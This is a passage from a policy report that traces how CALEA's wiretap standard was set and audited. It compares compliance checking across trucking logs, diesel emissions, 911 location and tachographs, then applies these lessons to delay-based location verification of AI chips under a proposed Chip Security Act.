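A subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) began writing a technical standard for CALEA's safe harbor in early 1995. In *Testimony of Thomas E. Wheeler* (1997), Wheeler, who led the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association, said 40 to 50 company representatives met for at least a week every month. By October 1995 they had a draft of more than 170 pages.

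In April 1996 the FBI began circulating its own document, the Electronic Surveillance Interface (ESI), which described how it wanted a carrier's network to connect to the equipment on which police collect intercepted calls, and what information the carrier should send. In one item, the FBI asked for delivery within half a second. According to Wheeler, some switches took several times longer than that just to react to a dialed digit.

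A House subcommittee heard both sides on October 23, 1997. Wheeler called the ESI a "de facto standard" and argued that CALEA expressly prohibited law enforcement from requiring one. He said the FBI had promoted it as a safe harbor while restricting its use, even though the safe harbor covers only publicly available standards. Neel (1997), in *Testimony of Roy Neel*, similarly complained for the United States Telephone Association that by insisting on the ESI, the FBI was in effect requiring specific designs.

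Michael Warren, who ran the FBI's CALEA section, denied that the agency had derailed the process. He said the FBI had liked the first drafts and withdrew its support when "critical requirements" disappeared, according to RCR Wireless' *Congress Questions Industry, FBI on Lack of CALEA Progress*. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998) supports part of the FBI's case, because it records that industry had asked for the ESI. It also reports that the Justice Department and the FBI claimed every capability still in dispute had appeared in industry's first working draft.

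The legal complaint was weak, since the design bar still lets the FBI recommend an interface, but the complaint about pressure was stronger. Wheeler said the FBI had repeatedly threatened to seek enforcement orders against carriers if they did not meet all its demands, and a carrier facing daily fines might treat a recommendation as an order. Even so, industry did not give in completely. Neel said the industry draft included more than 90% of the functions in the ESI but left out 11 items.

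### Two ballots and a punch list

Industry put its draft standard to a vote in the spring of 1997 under the rules of the American National Standards Institute, which allowed law enforcement agencies and privacy advocates to vote too. The FBI told police agencies around the country that the draft was a "disaster". Law enforcement voted unanimously against it, and it failed. Bill McCollum, the Florida Republican who chaired the House hearing, said the FBI seemed to have "used the system legitimately to stuff the ballot box".

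The TIA subcommittee revised the draft, accepting some of the FBI's changes. That fall, it held a second ballot under TIA's own rules. No law enforcement agency belonged to the sponsoring bodies, so only companies could vote, and they approved the draft unanimously. In December 1997, TIA and a second industry body published it as J-STD-025, an interim standard valid for three years. Neither ballot was a good test of whether the standard satisfied CALEA, because both results depended mainly on who could vote.

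The FBI's remaining demands, which it had cut from 11 to nine, became known as the "punch list". On March 27, 1998, the Justice Department and the FBI petitioned the FCC to add them to the standard.

A day earlier the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had petitioned for the opposite reason, arguing that J-STD-025 already gave the police too much. It objected to the reporting of a target's mobile phone location and to the handling of packet-mode communications, in which the network breaks a message into packets that carry both an address and content. J-STD-025 let carriers hand over whole packets even when a court had authorized the police to collect only the addressing information.

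Three other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wanted the FCC to reject the standard altogether. They said the process had effectively been open only to industry and law enforcement. TIA then asked the FCC to decide whether its standard included too much or too little.

### The FCC's 1999 decision

The FCC's *Third Report and Order*, released on August 31, 1999, accepted six of the nine punch list items. The table shows what happened to each item and the revenue that five manufacturers expected to earn from supplying it to carriers.

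| Capability | Estimate | FCC, 1999 | Appeals court, 2000 | FCC, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of conference calls set up by the target | $37 million | Accepted in part | Not reviewed | Kept |
| Messages when someone joins, leaves or goes on hold | $64 million | Accepted | Vacated | Reinstated |
| Target's use of features such as call forwarding | $35 million | Accepted | Vacated | Reinstated |
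| Network signals such as ringing and busy tones | $57 million | Accepted in part | Vacated | Reinstated |
| Time limits and time stamps for call data | $20 million | Accepted with looser limits | Not reviewed | Kept |
| Digits dialed after a call connects | $121 million | Accepted | Vacated | Reinstated |
| Messages confirming that a wiretap still works | $37 million | Refused | – | – |
| Tone showing that the delivery line works | $3 million | Refused | – | – |
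| Notice of changes to the target's services | $40 million | Refused | – | – |

The FCC asked whether each item fell within CALEA's four capability requirements. It accepted six because it found that they involved either the content of calls or call-identifying information, the data that identify a call's origin, direction, destination or termination. It rejected the other three because it found that they involved neither, although they would have helped the police run a wiretap. It added that the Act requires a carrier to be able to carry out a wiretap, not to prove continually that the wiretap is working.

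Cost was harder to judge. The manufacturers' estimates came to $916 million for J-STD-025 and $414 million for the whole punch list. The cellular association put the cost of J-STD-025 at more than $4 billion, while the Justice Department and the FBI said the manufacturers' figures were too high because carriers usually got discounts. In 1997 Neel had reported estimates of $217 million to $602 million for punch list software on just three major types of switch.

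The FCC treated the manufacturers' totals as a reasonable guide and found that no item's cost was "so exorbitant as to require automatic exclusion". Ameritech, a regional telephone company, had proposed excluding any item that cost more than 5% of the core standard. The FCC called that threshold arbitrary, though its own test had no numerical threshold. Ameritech's rule would have removed three of the six accepted items.

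The FCC did set numbers for timing, although CALEA itself does not. The FBI wanted carriers to deliver each message within three seconds 99% of the time, with a time stamp accurate to 100 milliseconds. It argued that this was a performance standard because carriers could choose how to meet it. TIA proposed eight seconds, 95% of the time, with time stamps accurate to about 200 milliseconds. The FCC adopted TIA's figures but, as the FBI wanted, measured the delay from when the data reached the point in the network where the carrier captured them. TIA had wanted to start measuring later, which could have left out some of the delay.

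The FBI was right, but a strict enough time limit can still rule out existing designs, so the choice between three seconds and eight mattered to carriers with slower networks.

The FBI also asked for a standardized delivery interface, which would have limited the number of protocols carriers could use to send intercepted calls. It said that without a limit, police might have to equip themselves for scores of protocols. Of the FBI's demands, this one came closest to dictating a design, and the FCC rejected it because nothing in the Act required such a limit. Carriers remained free to choose their protocols, so the police had to bear the cost of handling many different ones.

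The privacy groups won very little. The FCC kept the location feature but limited it to the cell site a phone used at the beginning and end of a call, and refused a request from the New York City police for more precise location information. It acknowledged that the treatment of packets raised significant privacy concerns, but allowed that treatment to continue as an interim measure while TIA looked for a better method.

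The FCC then sent the standard back to the TIA subcommittee to work out the technical details, with a deadline of March 30, 2000. FCC staff would follow the work but not take part, so the agency could stay impartial if another dispute arose. The revised standard, J-STD-025-A, came out that May.

### The appeals court and the 2002 order

Telephone companies and privacy groups challenged four of the six accepted items in court. On August 15, 2000, in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit vacated all four and sent them back to the FCC. The court upheld the requirement to report cell sites.

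The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) describes the court's objections. The court found CALEA ambiguous about whether call-identifying information meant only telephone numbers, and said the FCC could adopt a broader reading if it explained why. The ruling made industry's standard the starting point, which the FCC could change only where it found the standard deficient. The FCC had not identified any fault in J-STD-025's definitions. It also had not compared the cost of the four items with other ways of getting the same information, or explained how they would affect residential telephone rates.

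In April 2002 the FCC reinstated all four items and required carriers to provide them by June 30. Several companies had urged it to defer to the engineers who wrote J-STD-025. The FCC refused, reasoning that Congress had asked it to resolve disputes that industry and other interested parties could not settle, and that deferring to one side would defeat that purpose. The Justice Department and the FBI had argued that engineers know how to carry out a legal requirement but have no special expertise in what the law requires.

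The distinction between legal and engineering questions is useful, although the two overlap. Whether putting a caller on hold counts as call-identifying information is a legal question, while the format of the message that reports it is an engineering one. But the FCC needed to understand how switches handle a held call before it could answer the legal question.

The answer on cost had also changed, because the FBI had started paying manufacturers for the software under agreements that covered more than 90% of switches. Five manufacturers had also put all six items into a single upgrade, so removing one might not have saved anything. By April 2001, eight months after the court vacated four of the items, software for six major switches included all six. The cellular association had warned that the FBI's payments might lead carriers to adopt capabilities before anyone had decided whether they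 were lawful. Carriers could turn off individual items on most of those switches, which reduced the risk. The FBI got much of the software built by paying for it, although CALEA gave it no power to order the software.

### How hold messages became a requirement

The messages about conference calls show how much depended on definitions. The FBI wanted carriers to report when a target put someone on hold during such a call, and when anyone joined or left. It said that without these messages, investigators often could not tell who had heard a particular remark.

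The TIA subcommittee rejected the idea while working through the ESI. Wheeler accepted that the messages had investigative value, but said that joining or leaving a call had nothing to do with routing it through the network, and that no carrier collected the information for billing or anything else.

In the FCC's first proceeding, Bell Atlantic argued that the "termination" of a call meant a place in the network, not the moment someone hung up. TIA said its standard already reported people joining and leaving, so the only new information would be about holds. The FBI replied that the standard tracked changes in calls rather than in who was on them, so it could miss someone who joined. The FCC sided with the FBI in 1999. It reasoned that a join message appears to identify a communication's origin and a drop message its termination, while a hold temporarily changes the origin, termination or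 direction.

The FCC limited the requirement to cases where the carrier's own network generated a signal. If the target's office telephone system handled the hold, the carrier had nothing to report. The FCC's rule also required a result, that police be able to identify the parties to a conference call at all times, but left the details of the messages to TIA.

The court vacated the requirement a year later because J-STD-025 defined termination as the number of the party who ultimately receives a call, and the FCC had not said what was wrong with that definition. Putting someone on hold doesn't change that number, so the definition didn't cover hold messages.

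In 2002 the FCC found that the definition of "termination" in J-STD-025, the industry's standard, did not fit one of the standard's own diagrams. The diagram showed call waiting, with the held caller's connection ending at the target's switch instead of the target's telephone. The definition did not cover this because a switch is not a party to a call and has no directory number. The FCC redefined termination as "a party or place at the end of a communication path", which includes a switch holding a call. Under that definition, putting someone on hold creates a new termination, and the carrier must report it.

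The court made the FCC explain its decision better and examine the costs again, which had some value, but carriers ended up with much the same duty that the FCC had imposed more than two and a half years earlier.

### What the design bar achieved

Because of the design bar, the FBI could not impose the ESI and had to ask the TIA subcommittee, then petition the FCC. The FCC rejected three punch list items, the standardized interface, and the FBI's preferred time limits. It based those refusals mainly on the capability requirements and on cost, not on the design bar.

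Carriers still had to meet detailed federal requirements, including a time limit set in seconds. The four disputed items became mandatory three years and eight months after CALEA's original deadline, and more than six years after the FBI first circulated the ESI.

The dispute over standards caused only part of that delay. The FBI was also years late in telling carriers how many simultaneous wiretaps to plan for, and several companies told the FCC that this had held up the technical work. Even an FBI design would have taken time to build. TIA estimated that manufacturers would need about two years to design and test the punch list items, and carriers another year to install them.

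It is also unclear how much the delay hurt investigations. Neel testified in 1997 that law enforcement had not told his association of any court-ordered wiretap that a wireline carrier could not carry out. He represented those carriers, and his statement did not cover cellular companies.

The FCC also examined only the features that someone had formally challenged, a weakness that got less attention. Three privacy groups objected that this kept the rest of the standard from public scrutiny. They had a point. A process driven by complaints can miss problems that no party raises, and the lack of authentication that Landau later criticized was not among the 11 disputed features.

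### Who would decide for AI chips

Under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have both the FBI's interest in a strong mechanism and the FCC's job of judging whether a mechanism is good enough. It could act much faster than the FCC did. But chipmakers could force it to explain its decisions, as the carriers forced the FCC to, only if a court could review its reasons in the same way.

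Congress could separate the two jobs without creating a new agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department but does not enforce export controls, could judge whether a mechanism meets the standard. Export officials could argue for stricter requirements, as the FBI did before the FCC. Chipmakers would have a more neutral judge, though both offices would still answer to the Secretary of Commerce.

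A standards body would know more about the chips. TIA's committee included both manufacturers and the carriers that would have to pay for whatever it approved. A committee on AI chips might consist of only a few chip designers, all of which could lose sales under a strict standard. Adding cloud companies and security researchers would help, but the 1997 ballots show how easily a change in the voting rules can change the outcome.

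The committee's definitions would need as much scrutiny as its protocols. Suppose an industry standard counted a chip as verified if it had responded to a server once in the past 90 days. A smuggler could then move the chip the day after it responded and have almost three months before anyone noticed. The standard might fail because of that one definition, even with an excellent cryptographic protocol. J-STD-025 had a similar flaw: it left out hold messages because it defined a termination as a telephone number. Commerce should therefore decide how often a chip must respond and how precise the result must be, even if industry designs the check.

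For an agreement between the United States and China, an international organization would have to decide whether a design is good enough, because neither government would trust the other's regulator or chipmakers. But the organization could not resolve a deadlock the way American industry did in 1997, by holding another vote without the objectors. If both governments had a veto, either could block a standard indefinitely. The agreement would need a tie-breaking procedure whose decisions both governments agree in advance to accept, and that procedure may be harder to negotiate than the standard itself. It could use a technical panel with members from both countries and from neutral ones.

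CALEA's history can't show whether direct prescription would have worked better, because no one required carriers to build the ESI as written. Records of how many wiretaps failed between 1998 and 2002 for lack of the punch list items would help answer the question, as would figures on how often investigators used those items afterwards. If few wiretaps failed, the long dispute did the public little harm. The case for letting the government prescribe a design would be much stronger if many failed and manufacturers could have built what the FBI wanted in 1996 at a reasonable price.

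For chips, Commerce could gather better evidence through a trial. It could set one numerical target for location accuracy and resistance to tampering, then let several chipmakers meet it in their own ways while a government laboratory produced a single design for the same target. An independent team would attack all of them. Commerce would then compare how long each design took to deploy, what it cost, how much an attacker had to spend to defeat it, and how quickly its makers could repair a flaw. If the chipmakers' designs did as well as the government's, Commerce would have little reason to prescribe one. The trial would also test the companies' claims about their designs. If those claims often didn't match what the attackers found, industry should not have the final say on whether a design is good enough.

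## Whether the government can check what was built

If each chipmaker may build its own mechanism, officials have to distinguish equipment that works from equipment that only looks compliant. Supporters of a prescribed or certified design doubt that officials can do this. CALEA gave telephone carriers a similar freedom, and more than a decade after it passed, neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many of the country's telephone switches could carry out a wiretap that met the law's requirements.

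### The 2006 audit of CALEA

That finding comes from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). The auditors examined what the FBI had spent, how many switches complied, what had delayed the work, and how the delay had affected investigations. They also mailed a survey to a sample of 1,396 federal, state and local law enforcement officials.

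By then the FBI had spent about $450 million, mostly on licenses for wiretap software that carriers received for free. Carriers still had to activate the software on each switch, and the FBI counted a switch as compliant once they had. The table shows the FBI's national estimates beside figures that a few carriers gave the auditors for their own networks.

| Equipment | FBI's national estimate | Interviewed carriers' own figures |
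|---|---|---|
| Landline switches | 10–20% | 2,909 of 5,420 (54%) |
| Wireless switches from before 1995 | About 50% | None in use |
| Wireless switches from after 1995 | About 90% | 872 of 872 (100%) |

The gap for landline switches may exist only because the five landline carriers were not typical. Their answers varied widely, with one carrier reporting that it had activated the software on all 634 of its pre-1995 switches and another on none of its 1,900. Carriers with work left to do said they were waiting for the FBI to pay, since CALEA treats pre-1995 equipment as compliant until the government covers the cost of changing it. The carrier that had activated none was therefore within the law, even though FBI staff said that police could not properly conduct surveillance on such equipment.

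The FBI did not get its estimates by counting switches. It worked from carriers' requests for more time:

1. In 2000 about 1,400 carriers asked the FCC for a two-year extension, under an FBI program that let them install the software during their normal upgrades.
2. In 2004 only about 400 carriers asked for one.
3. The FBI concluded that the other 1,000 must now be compliant, since they had stopped asking.
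4. It assumed the same about the 15% to 20% of landline switches that had never been in the program.

This reasoning had several flaws. The 400 carriers were not necessarily among the original 1,400, so subtracting one number from the other meant little. A carrier that had not asked for more time might have finished the work, or it might have ignored the law. Nobody had a complete list of carriers, because the states license them and FCC officials said that state records were not always up to date. The auditors accepted that the FBI had used the best data available, but gave no assurance that its estimates were accurate. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General had reported the same percentages in 2004, which suggests that nobody was tracking progress closely.

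### What carriers filed and who tested the equipment

A carrier that wanted more time to comply with CALEA had to petition the FCC, and if it also wanted the FBI's support, it gave the FBI a schedule for every switch in its network. A carrier that did not want an extension did not have to report how many of its switches complied. Section 229 of the Communications Act requires carriers to submit their wiretap security policies to the FCC. Those policies cover who may activate a wiretap and what records the carrier keeps, but they do not show whether the carrier's switches can deliver intercepted communications.

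In 2004 the auditors recommended that the FBI collect data on which switches complied. The FBI replied that carriers had no obligation to supply it. The Justice Department asked the FCC for rules that would let the FCC request the information. The FCC had not decided by November 2005, when the FBI mailed carriers a voluntary survey.

No outside test was required, so large carriers such as Verizon tested manufacturers' software themselves, and smaller ones often relied on shared laboratories. Some carriers told the Inspector General that they had to fix flawed wiretap software from manufacturers at significant expense, and they wanted a federal test facility. The FBI was willing to consider sponsoring tests, but it warned that checking every manufacturer's product in every carrier's network would be an enormous burden. It also pointed out that wiretap law had no exception allowing police to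 take part in tests on customers' real communications.

The auditors recommended that the FBI find out whether it could legally and practically sponsor tests. Over the next two years the FBI spent $96,878 on carrier testing, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008). That was about 2% of what it paid out of the CALEA fund in that period.

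The FBI's warning is good evidence that freedom of design makes checking harder. For example, SBC, a large telephone company, asked the FCC for more time because it did not think the wiretap software for its Siemens switches was ready. SBC expected the FBI to disagree on the basis of tests at a small rural carrier. It argued that its own network was vastly different, and that forcing it to accept the software would amount to dictating its network architecture, which it said CALEA prohibits.

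SBC may have been right about the engineering, but it overstated the law. The design bar is not an outright prohibition, although the Inspector General also summarized the section as one that "prevents" law enforcement from requiring specific designs. SBC used the bar as a reason to set aside a test result. A chipmaker could try the same argument if Congress copied the bar into a chip law without adding that the government may test a mechanism and act on the results.

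### Each wiretap is a test

A court-ordered wiretap tests the equipment under real conditions, so investigators can discover a failure without a laboratory. Verizon and some other carriers told the FCC that they had carried out hundreds of wiretaps and had always responded to requests. Some wireless companies admitted to the auditors that they had launched push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service for mobile phones, with no way to intercept it, and so had been unable to carry out some surveillance.

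But wiretap orders test equipment unevenly. Almost 90% of wiretaps were on wireless systems, so many landline switches were rarely tested. Some carriers had never received an order, and the FCC could not tell whether they were ready for one or were counting on never getting one. Several state and local police agencies also said they did not seek a court order when they already knew a carrier could not carry out the wiretap, so the worst equipment could go years without a recorded failure.

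An industry representative drew the opposite conclusion from the lack of recorded failures. Because the Justice Department had never used its power to seek an enforcement order, he inferred that no carrier had ever provably failed in its duty and deprived investigators of important evidence. The police agencies' explanation weakens that inference, and so does the FBI's explanation that FCC extensions had left it with nothing to enforce. But the FBI could not show the Inspector General how much the missing software had hurt surveillance.

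A chip security mechanism may get fewer useful tests than a telephone switch. Nobody learns whether a sensor can detect someone opening a chip's casing until someone opens one, which may never happen to most chips. A location check might run every day, but a forged reply could look just like a genuine one. Officials would have to arrange realistic tests themselves. Other equipment mandates give some idea of how well such tests work.

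### Truck logging devices

Federal law limits how long truck drivers may drive before they rest, and most must record their hours with an electronic logging device connected to the truck's engine. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking safety, proposed "minimum performance and design standards" for these devices, so the rule covers design as well as performance. Manufacturers build their own hardware and software to a federal specification, then certify their own products.

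For years the FMCSA added devices to its public list based on that declaration. FreightWaves' *67 ELDs revoked since January. 2 more just made the list* (2026) describes a process in which the manufacturer filled out a form and nobody from the agency plugged in the device to see whether it worked. In May 2026 the list held about 1,050 devices, and the FMCSA had revoked more than 250 others.

The pace then increased. Gallagher's *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026) reported that the agency had revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024. It revoked another 60 in 2026 before the middle of November, according to Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026). It revoked 121 on November 12, the date given in FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). Manufacturers withdrew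 12 more.

Land Line's *A 'historic' crackdown* reports that investigators found trucking companies could phone a support line and have someone erase a driver's hours while the truck was moving. In a video the Department of Transportation released, a driver makes such a call and gets another 14 hours within seconds. Some falsified logs showed trucks traveling at up to 130 miles per hour, because someone had squeezed a long drive into a shorter time.

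These manufacturers were selling cheating devices to customers who wanted them. Revocation did not always put the manufacturers out of business. The FMCSA revoked one company's Evo ELD device in October 2025 and another of its devices nine months later, after the company had changed its name to Ev ELD, according to FreightWaves' *3 of today's 10 FMCSA-revoked ELDs had already been pulled once* (2026).

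The number of revocations is a rough measure of cheating, because the FMCSA seldom explains why it revoked a device and the rise in 2026 partly reflects more enforcement. The agency reinstated one of the 121 devices within a week.

In December 2025 the FMCSA stopped listing devices automatically after self-certification. It now verifies a manufacturer's contact details, reviews specifications and photographs of the device, and compares each application with its lists of current and revoked devices, according to CCJ's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze*. In Heavy Duty Trucking, trucking consultant Brandon Wiseman calls this a more hands-on approach by an agency that had not historically tested devices or verified manufacturers' claims. The new checks should make it harder for a company to return under a new name, but the agency cannot tell from a photograph whether the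 manufacturer runs a support line for erasing hours.

The FMCSA may also end self-certification, and in November Land Line expected it to propose new rules soon. Canada already requires an outside body to certify the devices.

### Diesel cars

American limits on car exhaust are also performance standards, but they set an exact number and require a test before sale. For Volkswagen's diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015, the limit on nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. A manufacturer could use any engine and exhaust system that met the limit. The manufacturer ran the car through a set driving cycle in a laboratory and sent the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which repeated some of the tests.

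Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software monitored signals including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. If these matched the laboratory test cycle, the car ran its full emissions controls. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The notice covered nearly 500,000 cars sold in the United States.

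Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A week after issuing its notice, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under conditions they could not predict. The European Union has required road tests for new models since 2017.

Prescribing the emissions equipment would not have prevented this fraud, because the cars already had it and the software reduced its effect. Chip firmware could cheat in the same way if it could detect an official test, for example because every test request came from the same laboratory server.

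### Finding emergency callers

The FCC has used numerical targets and independent testing to improve the location information that mobile carriers send to 911 centers. Carriers may choose their own technology, but they must report how high up a caller is, to within three meters, for 80% of indoor calls from phones that can measure this. The 911 center needs that information when the caller is inside a tall building.

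The FCC had evidence for that number. The FCC (2015) required the national carriers to use an independently administered test bed, in which testers place calls from real buildings in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas. In the 2018 round, one company's technology located 80% of calls to within 1.8 meters and another's to within 4.8 meters, according to RCR Wireless News' *What is Z-axis location information for wireless 911 calls?*. The wireless industry proposed a five-meter standard, but the FCC could use the test results to judge for itself what was possible, and it chose three meters.

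The freedom to choose a design helped when the industry's first plan failed. Carriers had promised to build a national database of indoor Wi-Fi hotspots and beacons but gave up in early 2020. Meanwhile, Google and Apple were improving the location software in their phones. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025) reports that the share of emergency calls using this kind of technology rose from 17% in 2017 to 80% in 2022. If the FCC had required the database, it would have had to rewrite its rule.

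The three national carriers certified in June 2022 that they met the three-meter standard, a year later than planned and after each had paid $100,000 to settle an FCC investigation. To meet it, they averaged their results across the four kinds of area, weighted by where emergency calls came from. Most calls come from suburbs, so urban results counted for less. Suppose 70% of calls come from suburbs, where a technology succeeds 90% of the time, and 30% come from cities, where it succeeds 60% of the time. The average is 81%, so the technology passes even though it fails in the areas with the most tall buildings.

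In March 2025 the FCC proposed to end this averaging and require each technology to pass in every kind of area. The carriers' test reports are confidential, and the FCC also proposed giving three public safety organizations access to the data and the right to challenge results.

The FCC credits its rules with significant improvements in accuracy, but it tested for accuracy without making sure that 911 centers could use the results. It found that the centers frequently could not use the height they received, because carriers reported height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, as the rules required, instead of height above the ground. A firefighter who learns that a caller is at 180 meters on that scale still doesn't know which floor to search. The most useful information is a street address with an apartment or room number, and carriers supplied that for only about 0.9% of calls.

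### The digital tachograph

The European Union regulates truck drivers' hours with a much more tightly prescribed device. Heavy trucks and buses must carry a tachograph, which records driving and rest times. The regulation that introduced the digital version fills 252 pages of the EU's official journal. Authorities approve each model before sale, approved workshops install and seal it, and inspectors stop trucks to check it. Among these mandates, the tachograph is the closest to a chip mechanism that a government both prescribes and certifies.

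Drivers and trucking companies still tampered with the tachograph. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) counted about 300,000 offenses involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008, or roughly 3%. That figure includes older tachographs that recorded on paper discs. The true rate could be higher or lower, because inspectors tend to stop suspicious trucks but also miss well-hidden tampering. British authorities informally reported fraud or manipulation in 10% to 20% of their checks.

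Much of the fraud bypassed the approved recorder. Some drivers used magnets to alter the signal from the truck's motion sensor. Others borrowed a colleague's driver card, or reported their own card lost to get a second one. The EU had set no minimum strength for the seals, and fakes were on sale online. Inspectors also relied on help from workshops, but an estimated 30% of those that serviced the older tachographs had been involved in fraud.

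The prescribed design also became outdated. By 2010, some of the encryption it required was too weak for the security certification of the time, and the law had no procedure for keeping up with advances in code-breaking. The EU had already amended the technical rules ten times.

A common design did help inspectors learn to recognize tampering, which often left a record of impossible braking or acceleration. The Commission reported that enforcement officials widely agreed the digital device was a great improvement on paper. The Maremma e Tirreno Chamber of Commerce's *The tachograph* reports that in 2002, before the digital device arrived, officials found about 70,000 frauds or attempted frauds in a million vehicles checked, or about 7%. The 7% and the later 3% may count different offenses. Most trucks still had paper tachographs in 2008, so the digital device can't account for much of the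 drop.

The current version, the "smart tachograph", records the vehicle's position by satellite, according to the European Commission. Since August 2025, heavy vehicles working outside the EU country where they are registered have had to carry a second version that records border crossings and resists tampering better, according to EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport*. Inspectors still check vehicles by hand. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) reports that they checked 3,564,138 vehicles at the roadside in the latest two-year period it covers.

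### Freedom of design or strength of checking

| Mandate | Freedom of design | Strength of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | High, with an optional industry standard | Weak: no compulsory outside test, though real wiretaps expose some failures | Unknown; FBI estimates ranged from 10–20% to 90%, depending on the equipment |
| Truck logging devices | Medium | Weak: self-certification, with revocation afterwards | 121 revocations in one day, from a list of about 1,050 six months earlier |
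| Diesel emissions | High | Medium: a laboratory test that software could recognize | Up to 40 times the limit on the road, in nearly 500,000 cars |
| Emergency-call location | High | Fairly strong: an independent test bed, but with averaged and confidential results | Carriers certified the three-meter target; usable addresses on 0.9% of calls |
| Digital tachograph | Low | Strong: approval before sale, workshop seals and roadside checks | Offenses in about 3% of checks, including paper tachographs |

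Freedom of design does not explain these outcomes well. Car manufacturers and mobile carriers both had to meet a numerical target and could choose their own technology, yet Volkswagen cheated while emergency-call location improved. Tachograph makers had little freedom, but tampering persisted.

How strictly the government checked compliance fits the results better, though not perfectly. Where manufacturers only had to sign a form, some helped customers cheat for a fee. The government checked so little under CALEA that nobody can say how well carriers complied. But Volkswagen passed an official test for years. A road test exposed the cheating because Volkswagen's software did not recognize that the car was being tested. So it also matters whether a test resembles the conditions in which the equipment has to work.

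Five hand-picked cases cannot prove causation. Some were chosen because they are famous failures, and their outcomes are in different units, so a 3% offense rate cannot be ranked against 121 revocations. Stricter checking also uncovers more cheating, which can make a well-policed mandate look worse than a neglected one.

The users' motives may explain the results as much as the checking does. Someone calling 911 wants to be found, whereas a driver who is over the limit wants an inaccurate log. A chip smuggler, like the driver, benefits from inaccurate data. The emergency-call test bed never had to measure how well a technology resists callers who lie about their location, so its success is weak evidence that a similar test bed would work for chips.

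Comparing the United States with Canada would be more informative, because both regulate the same kind of device for the same purpose but only Canada requires outside certification. The case for certification would be stronger if inspectors found falsified logs much less often on devices certified for Canada, and the difference held for similar companies and routes. The FMCSA's new vetting process also allows a before-and-after comparison of how many newly listed devices the agency later revokes.

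CALEA's design bar did not itself prevent the government from checking compliance. Congress could have kept the bar and still required carriers to report which switches complied, or paid for an independent laboratory. How much design freedom adds to the cost of testing depends on how many designs companies build. The emergency-call test bed's latest round covered two technologies, Google's and Apple's, while the FMCSA had about 1,050 truck logging devices to police. Because Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, the number of designs to test might be closer to the number for phones. Commerce could then afford to test each mechanism in ways its firmware could not detect, and to repeat the tests on chips that buyers had already had for months.

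## How far location checks on AI chips can be relied on

A buyer may keep an AI chip for years after Commerce has tested its location check, and some buyers will want the check to fail. A telephone carrier runs its own wiretap equipment and seldom wants a tap to fail, since it gains nothing from the failure and may face a court order if it doesn't help. The suspect in a wiretap case usually can't get at the switch. But a smuggler who buys chips has them in hand, and can unplug them, keep them off the internet, or pay a specialist to study them for months.

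Most buyers are not smugglers, and many would accept a location check in return for easier access to chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, said the company would adopt Nvidia's monitoring tool if that helped it get approval for sales there (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A rule can use this willingness by requiring buyers to prove where their chips are. If Commerce investigates every chip that fails to send a reply confirming its location, a smuggler who unplugs a chip will trigger an investigation. To avoid one, the smuggler has to fake the reply, which is harder than unplugging the chip.

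### How a delay-based check works

Ping-based location verification, as the Chip Security Act's June 2026 text calls it, relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals often can't get through data center walls and attackers can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

A delay-based check has five steps:

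1. The verifier sets up a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place.
2. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its own private cryptographic key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock and confirms that the signature came from the right key. Because the number is new, the chip's holder can't replay an old reply.
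5. The verifier multiplies the round-trip time by the signal's speed and divides by two. The result is the farthest away the chip could be.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from a chip 10 milliseconds after sending a request. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so at 5 milliseconds each way, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the limit is 1,500 kilometers. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, where market vendors have openly sold restricted Nvidia chips, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore.

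A reply after 40 milliseconds would be much less useful, because the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometers by fiber. It could be in Shenzhen, or across the street from the landmark on a congested network. Congestion can only add delay, so the verifier can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply. If a holder deliberately slows every reply, the possible area grows, perhaps to the whole globe, and AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could treat an unusually large area as a sign of tampering.

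The verifier also has to decide what signal speed to assume. For a verifier in Singapore to rule out that a chip is in Shenzhen, the chip's reply must arrive within about 26 milliseconds if signals are assumed to travel at fiber speed, or about 17 if they are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a smuggler could use unusually fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is. This could fool a verifier who estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not one who uses the vacuum speed. A cautious verifier would therefore use the vacuum speed and accept a larger area where the chip might be.

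The measured response time includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. If the verifier counts 5 milliseconds of computing as travel time, the fiber limit grows by 500 kilometers. Subtracting the expected computing time tightens the limit, but a smuggler who computed the signature faster than expected could then hide some extra distance.

### How precise the check has to be

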